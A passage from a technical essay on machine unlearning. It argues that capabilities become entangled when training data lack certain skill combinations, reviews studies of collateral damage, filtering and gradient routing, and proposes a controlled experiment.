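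How much the units mix the two skills depends on the weight penalty. When the penalty is very light, one of the best codes has a general unit proportional to $g - 0.25h$ and a special unit proportional to $h$. The general unit is 25% less active in texts that also use the special skill, and the readout makes up the difference from the special unit. If a developer deletes the special unit, the readout of the general skill falls to 75% of its correct value in those texts and stays correct in all the others. The general unit still has a distinct level of activity in those texts, so a nonlinear readout could detect the special skill after the deletion.

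For any nested pair, the reduction works out to

$$\frac{1}{1+\sqrt r},$$

where $r$ is the number of texts that use only the general skill for each text that uses both. Here $r$ is 9. If 9% of texts used both skills and only 1% used the general skill alone, the reduction would be 75%, and deleting the special unit would ruin most uses of the general skill. The theory thus gives a reason to worry most about special skills that account for most of the use of a general one.

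In the original example, the mixed code uses only about 2% less activity energy than the separate code with the same readout weight. With $\lambda = 1$, the reduction shrinks from 25% to about 0.5%.

If the data also includes a few texts that use the special skill alone, say one in a million, the unit $g - h$ needs a bias of 1 to stay nonnegative on them. This raises its mean squared activity from 0.09 to about 1.27. The best code then gives each skill its own unit, unless the allowed error is large enough for the network to ignore such rare texts.

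### Overlap inside a model makes removal harder

Testing this account means checking whether combinations in the data affect how much two capabilities overlap inside a model, and whether this overlap makes removal harder. The evidence for the second effect is much better and comes from machine unlearning, which tries to delete knowledge from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Researchers choose a forget set of examples to remove and a retain set on which the model should perform as before. They call harm to anything outside the forget set collateral damage.

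Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, trained image classifiers and chose forget sets of 3,000 images with low, medium or high entanglement. Their score uses activity in the layer just before the output, and divides the spread within the forget and retain sets by the distance between the two sets' averages. For one classifier, the three forget sets scored about 310, 1,077 and 1,612. When entanglement was high, every unlearning method they tried produced a model that matched one retrained without the forget set less closely. Results worsened most for methods that teach the model wrong labels for the forgotten images, perhaps because the model also learns the wrong labels for retained images with similar activity.

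But different forget sets contain different images, so something other than entanglement could explain the result. Zhao and colleagues found that, for most methods, images the model had memorised were harder to forget. Because they measured entanglement in the trained model, their experiment also doesn't show what in the data produced it.

Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, kept the data and the unlearning methods fixed and varied only the model. They trained six language models of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia. In each layer they set aside 1 of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. For a share of the training that ranged from none to all across the six models, biology articles updated only these parameters, and the models had to predict a tenth of the other texts without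 them. The larger this share was, the further apart biology and other texts were in the final layer's activity.

The researchers then tried to remove biology, which made up about 3.7% of the training text, using three standard methods. They compared the models once their error on biology had risen by the same amount. With two of the methods, damage to other topics in the least entangled models was about a quarter of that in the most entangled one. With the third, the damage was lower by a factor of only 1.3, and the standard errors overlapped. One intermediate model also did not fit the trend under one method. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that the special training may have changed more than entanglement. Still, this is the strongest evidence that overlap inside a model causes collateral damage.

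All six models in the experiment trained on the same articles, so the frequency of each combination of topics was the same across models, yet they ended up with different amounts of entanglement. Co-occurrence counts could therefore at most predict entanglement for a given training procedure.

In image generators too, how entangled concepts are depends on the model. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) reports that nine of ten concepts overlapped in SDXL's text encoder, while none of the five tested in FLUX's T5 text encoder overlapped measurably. It also reports that erasing a concept does more damage when the concept is more entangled with others. With one erasure method, "castle" (estimated entanglement 0.27) scored 31.96 and "dog" (0.89) scored 1.81, where a lower score means more damage.

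### What properties of the text predict

Several studies predict damage from how similar the retained texts are to the forgotten ones. In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) built 100 forget sets of 50 Wikipedia passages each, covering ten topics, and removed each set from two language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They measured damage by perplexity, which rises as a model predicts text less well. When they removed passages from Llama-3.1-8B by gradient ascent (training that raises the model's error on the forget set), perplexity rose 5.2-fold on the forgotten passages, 3.8-fold on other passages about the same topic and 2.4-fold on passages about other topics. Accuracy on questions about the three groups of passages fell by 9.3, 3.6 and 2.9 percentage points respectively.

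Su and colleagues then tried to predict the damage before any unlearning, using 80 features of the forgotten and evaluated texts. On a topic not used for fitting, the best of three predictors explained 58% to 89% of the variance, depending on the model and the unlearning method. The most useful feature was the distance between the average embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) of the two sets of texts. Their rank correlations are harder to interpret, because for one unlearning method they report 0.86 to 0.90 across both models in one place and 0.59 for Llama in another.

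These features describe the passages, not how often the pretraining corpus combines their topics. Similar texts probably call on the same skills, so similarity may stand in for co-occurrence, but it can't show which combinations the corpus lacks. The same limitation applies to *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026), which finds that performance drops more on retained examples that are closer to the forget set in the model's internal activity.

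*RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) reports the same decline with distance for hazardous knowledge. It starts from a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), and adds 352,961 questions generated from Wikipedia articles at increasing distances from the test's topics. All eight unlearning methods tested on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model lowered accuracy most near the hazardous topics, and for most methods accuracy recovered further away. Accuracy fell much more on the original test questions than on questions about closely related material, which suggests that the methods suppress particular wordings more than the underlying knowledge. If so, collateral damage is a poor measure of how entangled the knowledge is.

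Rinberg and colleagues suggest that some of the damage comes from concepts that merely appear together in the training data, but they don't test this. Two of the methods each produced nearly the same damage curve in every model the researchers tried, so they attribute the curve's shape to the method. But models trained on similar web text would also share many co-occurrence statistics, so this comparison can't rule out an effect of the data.

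A small loss on a general test is weak evidence that nearby skills are intact. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the WMDP cybersecurity questions from 43.10% to 26.47%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, fell only from 58.90% to 58.05%. Damage would most likely appear on questions about ordinary programming and network administration, which make up little of such a test.

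### Direct counts of co-occurrence

Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, counted co-occurrence directly in the pretraining text of OLMo-7B, which is public. For facts such as a country's capital, they counted how often the two names appeared within 200 tokens of each other. They then tried to remove either common or rare facts from the model, with median counts at least 100 times apart. For the same loss of general performance, the rare facts were easier to remove.

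A controlled experiment confirmed that repeating a fact in training makes it harder to remove, at least under two of the three methods tested. Small models of 20 to 210 million parameters were trained on 10,000 invented biographies, some of which appeared ten times as often as the others. After the 20-million-parameter model had stopped answering questions about people's employers, its accuracy at completing the biographies was about 20 points higher for the people it had seen more often. But the co-occurrence count measures how strongly a model links the two halves of one fact, not how much two capabilities overlap. *LMEnt* (2025) reports a similar result for editing. A model more readily accepts a false replacement fact in its prompt when the original pair rarely appeared together in training.

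Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, came closer to measuring connections between different pieces of knowledge. They built one graph from the Harry Potter books and another from Wikipedia articles about US senators, linking names that appeared together. They scored each question by how strongly its names connected to the rest of the graph. Before unlearning, four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters were more likely to answer high-scoring questions correctly, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51.

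The effect of unlearning on the correlation depended on the method. After a method that trains the model to give generic answers, the correlation was still positive, between 0.16 and 0.33. After gradient ascent with a penalty for changing other outputs, it was negative in all eight combinations of model and subject, between −0.14 and −0.25. More connected facts were therefore more likely to survive the first method and less likely to survive the second. The researchers also changed the scores by rewriting questions to name more people or things, and recall moved in the direction expected from each correlation. But extra names give a model more clues, so this isn't a clean test of entanglement. The study didn't measure harm to knowledge outside the forget set.

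Image generators provide the closest examples of nesting. A picture containing nudity contains a person, but most pictures of people contain no nudity. *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) uses this pair to explain the problem of harmless concepts that accompany an erased one, and reports that existing methods lose stars when they erase Van Gogh and fresh water when they erase tench, a freshwater fish. *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026) identified neurons for "Cat" and for "Cat on a Table". The two concepts shared 7 neurons and had 17 and 20 of their own. The nested example predicts partial sharing, but the overlap could also arise because both concepts require drawing a cat, regardless of what the training data lack.

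None of these studies tests range independence as a predictor of entanglement in a language model. Dorrell and colleagues tested it in small networks with known sources. The language-model studies measure how often things occur together or how similar they are, and neither measure is enough to determine whether a specialized skill ever occurs without the general one.

### Why the count is hard to make

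Researchers have no agreed way to divide a model's abilities into separate capabilities. Rinberg and colleagues deliberately leave open what a concept is and how to measure the distance between two of them. The WMDP questions that researchers use to define hazardous knowledge include much that is harmless. *Token Buncher* (2025) gives the example of a question about methods for screening DNA orders, which is a defensive skill. How the capabilities are divided can determine whether one ever appears without another in the training data. If the general skill is "biology", every text on viruses uses it by definition, so virology can never occur alone. If it is "biology apart from viruses", some texts on viruses may hardly use it, so virology can occur largely without the general skill.

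Texts also use skills to different degrees, so someone has to choose a threshold for "uses the skill", or work with graded values and rely on the most extreme texts. Labelling errors matter even more. Imagine a truly nested corpus of a billion texts, 10 million of which use the special skill. If a classifier misses the general skill in 1% of those 10 million, 100,000 texts will appear to use the special skill alone, and the exact theorem will wrongly predict separate units. Setting a minimum frequency would remove most of these errors, but it would require knowing how rare a text must be before the network ignores it.

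Invented facts avoid the labelling problem but may be too easy to remove. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) tested unlearning on two models that handle both images and text. Both lost facts learned in fine-tuning within the first pass, while knowledge from pretraining faded much more slowly. The paper attributes this to invented facts having fewer connections to the model's other knowledge. If so, tests that use them will underestimate collateral damage.

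The last obstacle would remain even with perfect labels, because two skills may rarely appear in the same text and still need the same computation, as identifying a bacterium and identifying a virus might. In *Convex Efficient Coding*, such skills correspond to sources whose effects on the data point in similar directions, and rare skills are very sensitive to this similarity. Suppose that two skills each appear in 1% of texts, independently. With a very light weight penalty, the paper's condition implies that the best code keeps the skills separate only if the cosine between their directions is below the share of one skill's texts that also use the other. That share is 0.01 here, whereas the two uniform sources discussed earlier could be kept separate at cosines up to 0.75.

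The limit is so low because a unit that responds to either of two rare skills needs no bias and uses barely more activity energy than two separate units, so even a slight saving in readout weight makes sharing worthwhile. With a cosine of 0.1, the shared unit accounts for about 5% of each skill's squared weight. If half of each skill's texts also used the other skill, the limit would rise to 0.5. More frequent co-occurrence can therefore favour separate units for skills that share computation.

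## Can training data be changed so that a capability becomes removable?

If two skills share units because one combination is missing from the corpus, adding texts with that combination should separate them. In the nested pair described earlier, no text uses the special skill without the general one. The theory therefore implies that a developer who wants to delete the special skill later should add texts that use it alone. Making the two skills less correlated is not enough while that combination is still missing.

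The evidence for this advice comes from small networks with known sources. Dorrell and colleagues found that missing corners, where the data lacks some combinations of extreme source values, did more damage than correlation. In language models, the evidence is better for methods that keep a capability out of the training data or control which parameters learn it.

### Reweighting, resampling and writing new texts

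A developer can reweight a corpus, by counting errors on some texts more heavily, or resample it, by showing some texts more often. Both change the frequencies of combinations already in the corpus, but neither can add a missing combination, because a frequency of zero stays zero under any weight.

For the nested pair, reweighting can only change $r$, the number of general-only texts for each text that uses both skills. If the weight penalty is light, deleting the special unit reduces the general skill by a fraction $1/(1+\sqrt r)$ in texts that use both. If texts with both skills count a tenth as much, $r$ rises from 9 to 90 and the damage falls from 25% to 9.5%. Excluding these texts, which is data filtering, would remove the damage, but the model would then never learn the special skill.

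Reweighting is more useful when the combination occurs but is so rare that the network doesn't learn it, because a higher weight increases the loss on those examples and can make the network learn it. If the corpus has only a handful of such texts, though, a very high weight will probably make the model memorise them instead of learning the skill.

Alternatively, people can write the missing texts or have a language model write them. One of these texts would be enough for a network that had to represent every text exactly, but a network that tolerates errors changes more gradually as more are added. The table gives a rough calculation for the nested pair with ReLU units, assuming that errors count 100 times as much as activity energy and that the total squared readout weight is 2.

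| Change to the corpus | Share of texts that use the special skill alone | Damage to the general skill in texts that use both |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 25% |
| Texts with both skills count a tenth as much | 0% | 9.5% |
| One new text for every 100 that use both skills | 0.01% | 18% |
| One new text for every 10 that use both skills | 0.1% | 5.5% |

Some combinations of skills are hard or impossible to write text for. A bare list of viruses and their genome lengths uses some virology and little general biology, but a text that explains how a virus spreads needs both. Rephrasing existing texts doesn't help. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper on filtering hazardous biology out of training data, includes prompts for a language model to turn a scientific document into a lecture or an exam. The lecture must keep all the technical terms and data, so it will use much the same skills as the original.

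Equalising frequencies can be counterproductive when two rare skills share computation, because such skills stay separate more easily if they often occur together. A developer who deleted texts containing both skills to make them independent would encourage mixing. Adding texts that contain both skills helps in this case, whereas a nested pair calls for texts that contain the special skill alone.

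### Training on correlated factors

The most extensive evidence on correlated sources comes from image models. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) trained 4,260 models on images in which two factors, such as an object's size and the viewing angle, were correlated. They sampled the two factors from a band around a diagonal line and varied the band's width, measured as a fraction of each factor's range.

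The table shows how hard it was to separate the two factors in the units of models trained without labels. The middle column gives the frequency of the rarest corner relative to a combination on the diagonal, calculated from the sampling formula.

| Width of the band | Relative frequency of the rarest corner | Entanglement of size and angle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.000004 | 0.38 |
| 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
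| 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| No correlation | 1 | 0.08 |

The corners became rarer as the correlation grew, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. These models also mix correlated factors for another reason. They are variational autoencoders, whose training assumes that the units vary independently. Träuble and colleagues prove that if the true factors are correlated, such a model can fit the data perfectly only by mixing them. Filling in the corners would not change this, so the advice to supply missing combinations applies to networks that mix variables because of energy penalties.

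Two repairs worked without any new combinations of factors. In the first, the researchers labelled the two factors in 100 images, fitted a linear regression to predict the factors from the two mixed units, and replaced the units' activity with the predictions. Entanglement at the strongest correlation fell from 0.38 to 0.17, and using 10,000 labelled images lowered it only to 0.15. Linear regression failed in some cases, such as when a factor was a category with no natural order.

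In the second, they trained models on pairs of images that differed in a single factor. The models often separated the factors perfectly, even though both images in each pair came from the same correlated data. For a language model, the equivalent would be pairs of texts that differ only in whether they need the special skill.

One of the models with mixed units could also reconstruct images whose combination of size and angle had practically no chance of appearing in its training data. Mixed units therefore don't necessarily prevent a model from handling new combinations.

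### Asking only for factorised support

Another approach changes the training objective instead of the data. *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2022) drops the assumption that the factors are independent and assumes only that any value of one factor can occur with any value of another. This extends range independence from the extremes to all values.

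Their penalty takes a batch of data and, for each pair of units, lists every combination of the values that the two units took. It then finds the combination furthest from anything that actually occurred:

$$\sum_{i<j}\ \max_{z\,\in\, Z_i\times Z_j}\ \min_{z'\in\, Z_{ij}} \lVert z-z'\rVert .$$

Here $Z_i$ is the set of values that unit $i$ took, $Z_i\times Z_j$ contains every pairing of the two units' values, and $Z_{ij}$ contains the pairings that occurred. If two units have the activity patterns $(1,1)$, $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$, the missing pairing is $(-1,-1)$. Its distance to the nearest pairing that occurred is 2, so the penalty is 2. The penalty is zero if every pairing occurs, however rarely.

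The researchers scored each model from 0 to 100 by how far each unit helped predict only one factor. On Shapes3D, adding the penalty to a β-VAE raised the median score from 71.6 to 80.9 when one pair of factors was correlated, and from 38.0 to 63.5 when one factor was correlated with all the others. Scores on MPI3D, a harder dataset, remained low, rising from 11.8 to 16.1 when one factor was correlated with all the others.

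These gains don't show that the penalty finds the right variables when corners are missing. With one correlated pair, the band had a width of 0.1, so the rarest corner was effectively absent. Position along such a band and position across it combine more freely than the true factors do, so the penalty should favour encoding them instead. Träuble and colleagues found that their models' units typically encoded those two quantities. The penalty also raised the score from 70.7 to 91.2 when the factors were independent, so part of its benefit is unrelated to correlation. It checks only pairs of units, so it would miss the dependence in the example of three coin flips.

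### Filtering the capability out

A developer who doesn't need the special skill can remove the texts that teach it. This also removes the texts that use both skills, which make up a share $1/(1+r)$ of the general skill's data. That share is 10% in the nested example, but it could be 90% if most uses of the general skill also involved the special one.

Imperfect labels make the loss larger. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier used in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the hazardous biology texts, but only 44% of the texts it flagged were hazardous. Filtering with it removed more than 8% of the training data.

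Shilov and colleagues measured how much retraining it takes to undo filtering. They trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, leaving out either just the biology articles or also those on medicine, chemistry and the environment. They then retrained each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as a model trained on everything. This took 85 million tokens of biology for the narrow filter and 92 million for the broad one. The unfiltered training set contained about 137 million tokens of biology. A model treated with RMU, a standard unlearning method that disrupts a finished model's activity on the unwanted texts, needed only 13 million.

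A filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone puts in its prompt. The developer also has to train a separate model for users who legitimately need the capability.

### Steering gradients into chosen parameters

Gradient routing trains the model on the unwanted texts but restricts which parameters they change. The method, described in *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024), leaves the forward computation unchanged and blocks some of the gradients, which determine how each parameter changes. Texts labelled as unwanted then mainly update a reserved part of the network, which the developer deletes after training.

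Letting texts that use both skills update only the reserved parameters removes the cause of mixing in the nested pair. The general unit learns to respond less in those texts only if they can change its weights. If they can't, it learns from the other texts, and training does not push it to subtract the special skill. The general skill loses the same share of its data as it would with filtering.

The advantage over filtering appears when labels are incomplete. Once training on labelled texts has stored a subject in the reserved parameters, unlabelled texts on that subject tend to update the same parameters, an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Shilov and colleagues measured it in a model with 64 million parameters trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the language to remove. When 20% of the Spanish text had no label, the model after deletion performed as well on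 Spanish as an ordinary model would after training on 0.7% of that unlabelled text. This leakage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

Absorption can also draw in knowledge that the developer wants to keep. Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to one coordinate of the residual stream, but the coordinate also became associated with Oregon, Texas and Florida. In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, they routed 20 words related to virology to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss (prediction error) by 1.94 on general text and by 1.69 on the biology texts they wanted the model to forget. After a short repair on general text and retraining on two of the biology texts, the remaining increases were 0.03 on general text and 0.18 on the biology texts.

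Later versions do less damage. In a model trained on Wikipedia, Shilov and colleagues reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons per layer for biology. They also switched off the reserved parameters while training on some of the other articles, so that the rest of the network learned to work without them. After the reserved parameters were deleted, relearning biology took 92 million tokens, the same as with the broad filter. The method needed about 5% to 6% more computation to reach the same performance on general text.

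In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave each of four specialised domains, including virology and cybersecurity, its own small module in every layer. They report a compute ratio, the share of an ordinary model's training that would give the same performance. On removed domains, a lower ratio means better removal. When only half the training data had labels, the ratio on those domains was 0.60 for their method and 0.85 for filtering. When all the data had labels, the two methods performed about equally in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

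Roland and colleagues let half of the specialised batches also update the shared parameters, which helps the model learn the domain but weakens the separation. They warn that clean separation may be impossible with any method when capabilities overlap substantially. They also don't know whether the separation survives later training such as instruction tuning.

### Moving knowledge in a finished model

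Both filtering and gradient routing require training from scratch. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, start instead from a finished mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs called experts. Their method, REX, has four steps:

1. In each layer, copy the eight experts that the router picks more often for hazardous texts than for general ones.
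2. Train on both kinds of text, letting hazardous texts update only the copies among the experts and general texts only the originals.
3. Train the router to send hazardous tokens to the copies and keep general tokens away from them.
4. Delete the copies and use a light version of RMU to clean up what remains.

The table shows results for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on the biology questions in WMDP, where guessing scores 25%, and on MMLU. Fine-tuning used 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions without life-science material.

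| Model | WMDP biology before fine-tuning | WMDP biology after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 84.0% | 82.4% | 82.2% |
| RMU | 44.1% | 78.3% | 82.4% | 82.0% |
| REX | 32.4% | 42.8% | 77.2% | 78.7% |

Removal with REX lasted much better, but REX reduced general knowledge more. Jin and colleagues report a loss of under 3 points on MMLU, comparing the model with and without the copied experts. Compared with the original model, the loss is 5.2 points. Across three models, ten biology and health subjects made up 15% of the MMLU questions but 57% to 75% of the decline, so the loss was concentrated in neighbouring subjects. On another model, Intern-S2, fine-tuning after REX raised biology accuracy from 29.6% to 55.0%, compared with 82.0% after RMU.

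The comparison also favours REX in one respect. The researchers put the copied experts back before fine-tuning and deleted them again afterwards, so the experts could absorb any relearned biology. Someone who downloads the public model would have to fine-tune without those experts. The results in the table therefore show what a developer can do before release, but provide little evidence of how much biology an outsider could recover.

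### What the new examples cost

Supplying missing combinations carries a risk that filtering does not, because the new texts may improve the model's special skill. They show the model the skill in a new setting, and repetition makes knowledge harder to remove, as Krishnan and colleagues found for individual facts. If the deletion then failed, the model would be more dangerous than the original. For a hazardous skill, someone would also have to write or generate hazardous texts, which are a risk in themselves.

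A developer can limit the first drawback by replacing existing texts that use the special skill instead of adding more, so that the total number stays the same. The skill might still become more flexible, since the model can no longer rely on the general skill as a cue for when to use it. Filtering is safer if nobody needs the skill. New combinations are worth considering only when the developer wants a single model that offers the skill to trusted users and withholds it from everyone else, and gradient routing already does this and has better evidence behind it.

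### An experiment to test the advice

A test needs two harmless skills, chosen so that it is easy to write texts using any combination of them. The general skill could be reading an invented language, and the special skill could be converting dates from an invented calendar. The researchers would generate all the texts for these skills, so they would know which skills each text uses. The rest of the corpus would be ordinary English, and each model would have a few hundred million parameters.

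| Corpus | Language and calendar | Language only | Calendar only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested | 1% | 9% | 0% |
| Nested, weaker correlation | 1% | 11.3% | 0% |
| Nested, more varied | 1%, a tenth of it in a new genre | 9% | 0% |
| Completed | 0.9% | 9.1% | 0.1% |

Calendar texts make up 1% of every corpus, so no group gets more practice with dates than another. The second corpus has the same correlation between the skills as the completed one (0.27), but still lacks calendar dates in English texts. The third controls for the possibility that variety alone makes a skill easier to isolate. The researchers would also train one model with no calendar texts and another on the nested corpus with gradient routing.

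They would train each model from several random seeds, both with and without a penalty on MLP activity. They would then delete the neurons that matter most for dates, chosen on separate texts, until the model converted dates no better than the one that never saw the calendar. They would mainly measure how much accuracy the model lost in reading the invented language, especially in texts that contain dates. Deleting directions instead of neurons, as Saha and colleagues did in recurrent networks, would show whether the skills can be separated even if they share neurons.

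The theory predicts that, with the activity penalty, the completed corpus will lead to clearly less damage than the other three. The earlier rough calculation puts the damage at about 5% for the completed corpus, 23% for the one with weaker correlation and 25% for the other two. If the corpus with weaker correlation did as well as the completed one, dependence would matter more than the missing combination. If the varied corpus did as well, the benefit would come from variety. If the completed corpus did better without the activity penalty, the result would be useful to developers, since ordinary training has no such penalty, but it would need another explanation.

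The researchers should also record how well each model converts dates before the deletion, and how many tokens of calendar text it needs to relearn the skill afterwards. If the completed corpus gave the cleanest deletion but also the fastest relearning, it would suit a developer who keeps the weights private and controls access to the skill, but not one who publishes the weights.
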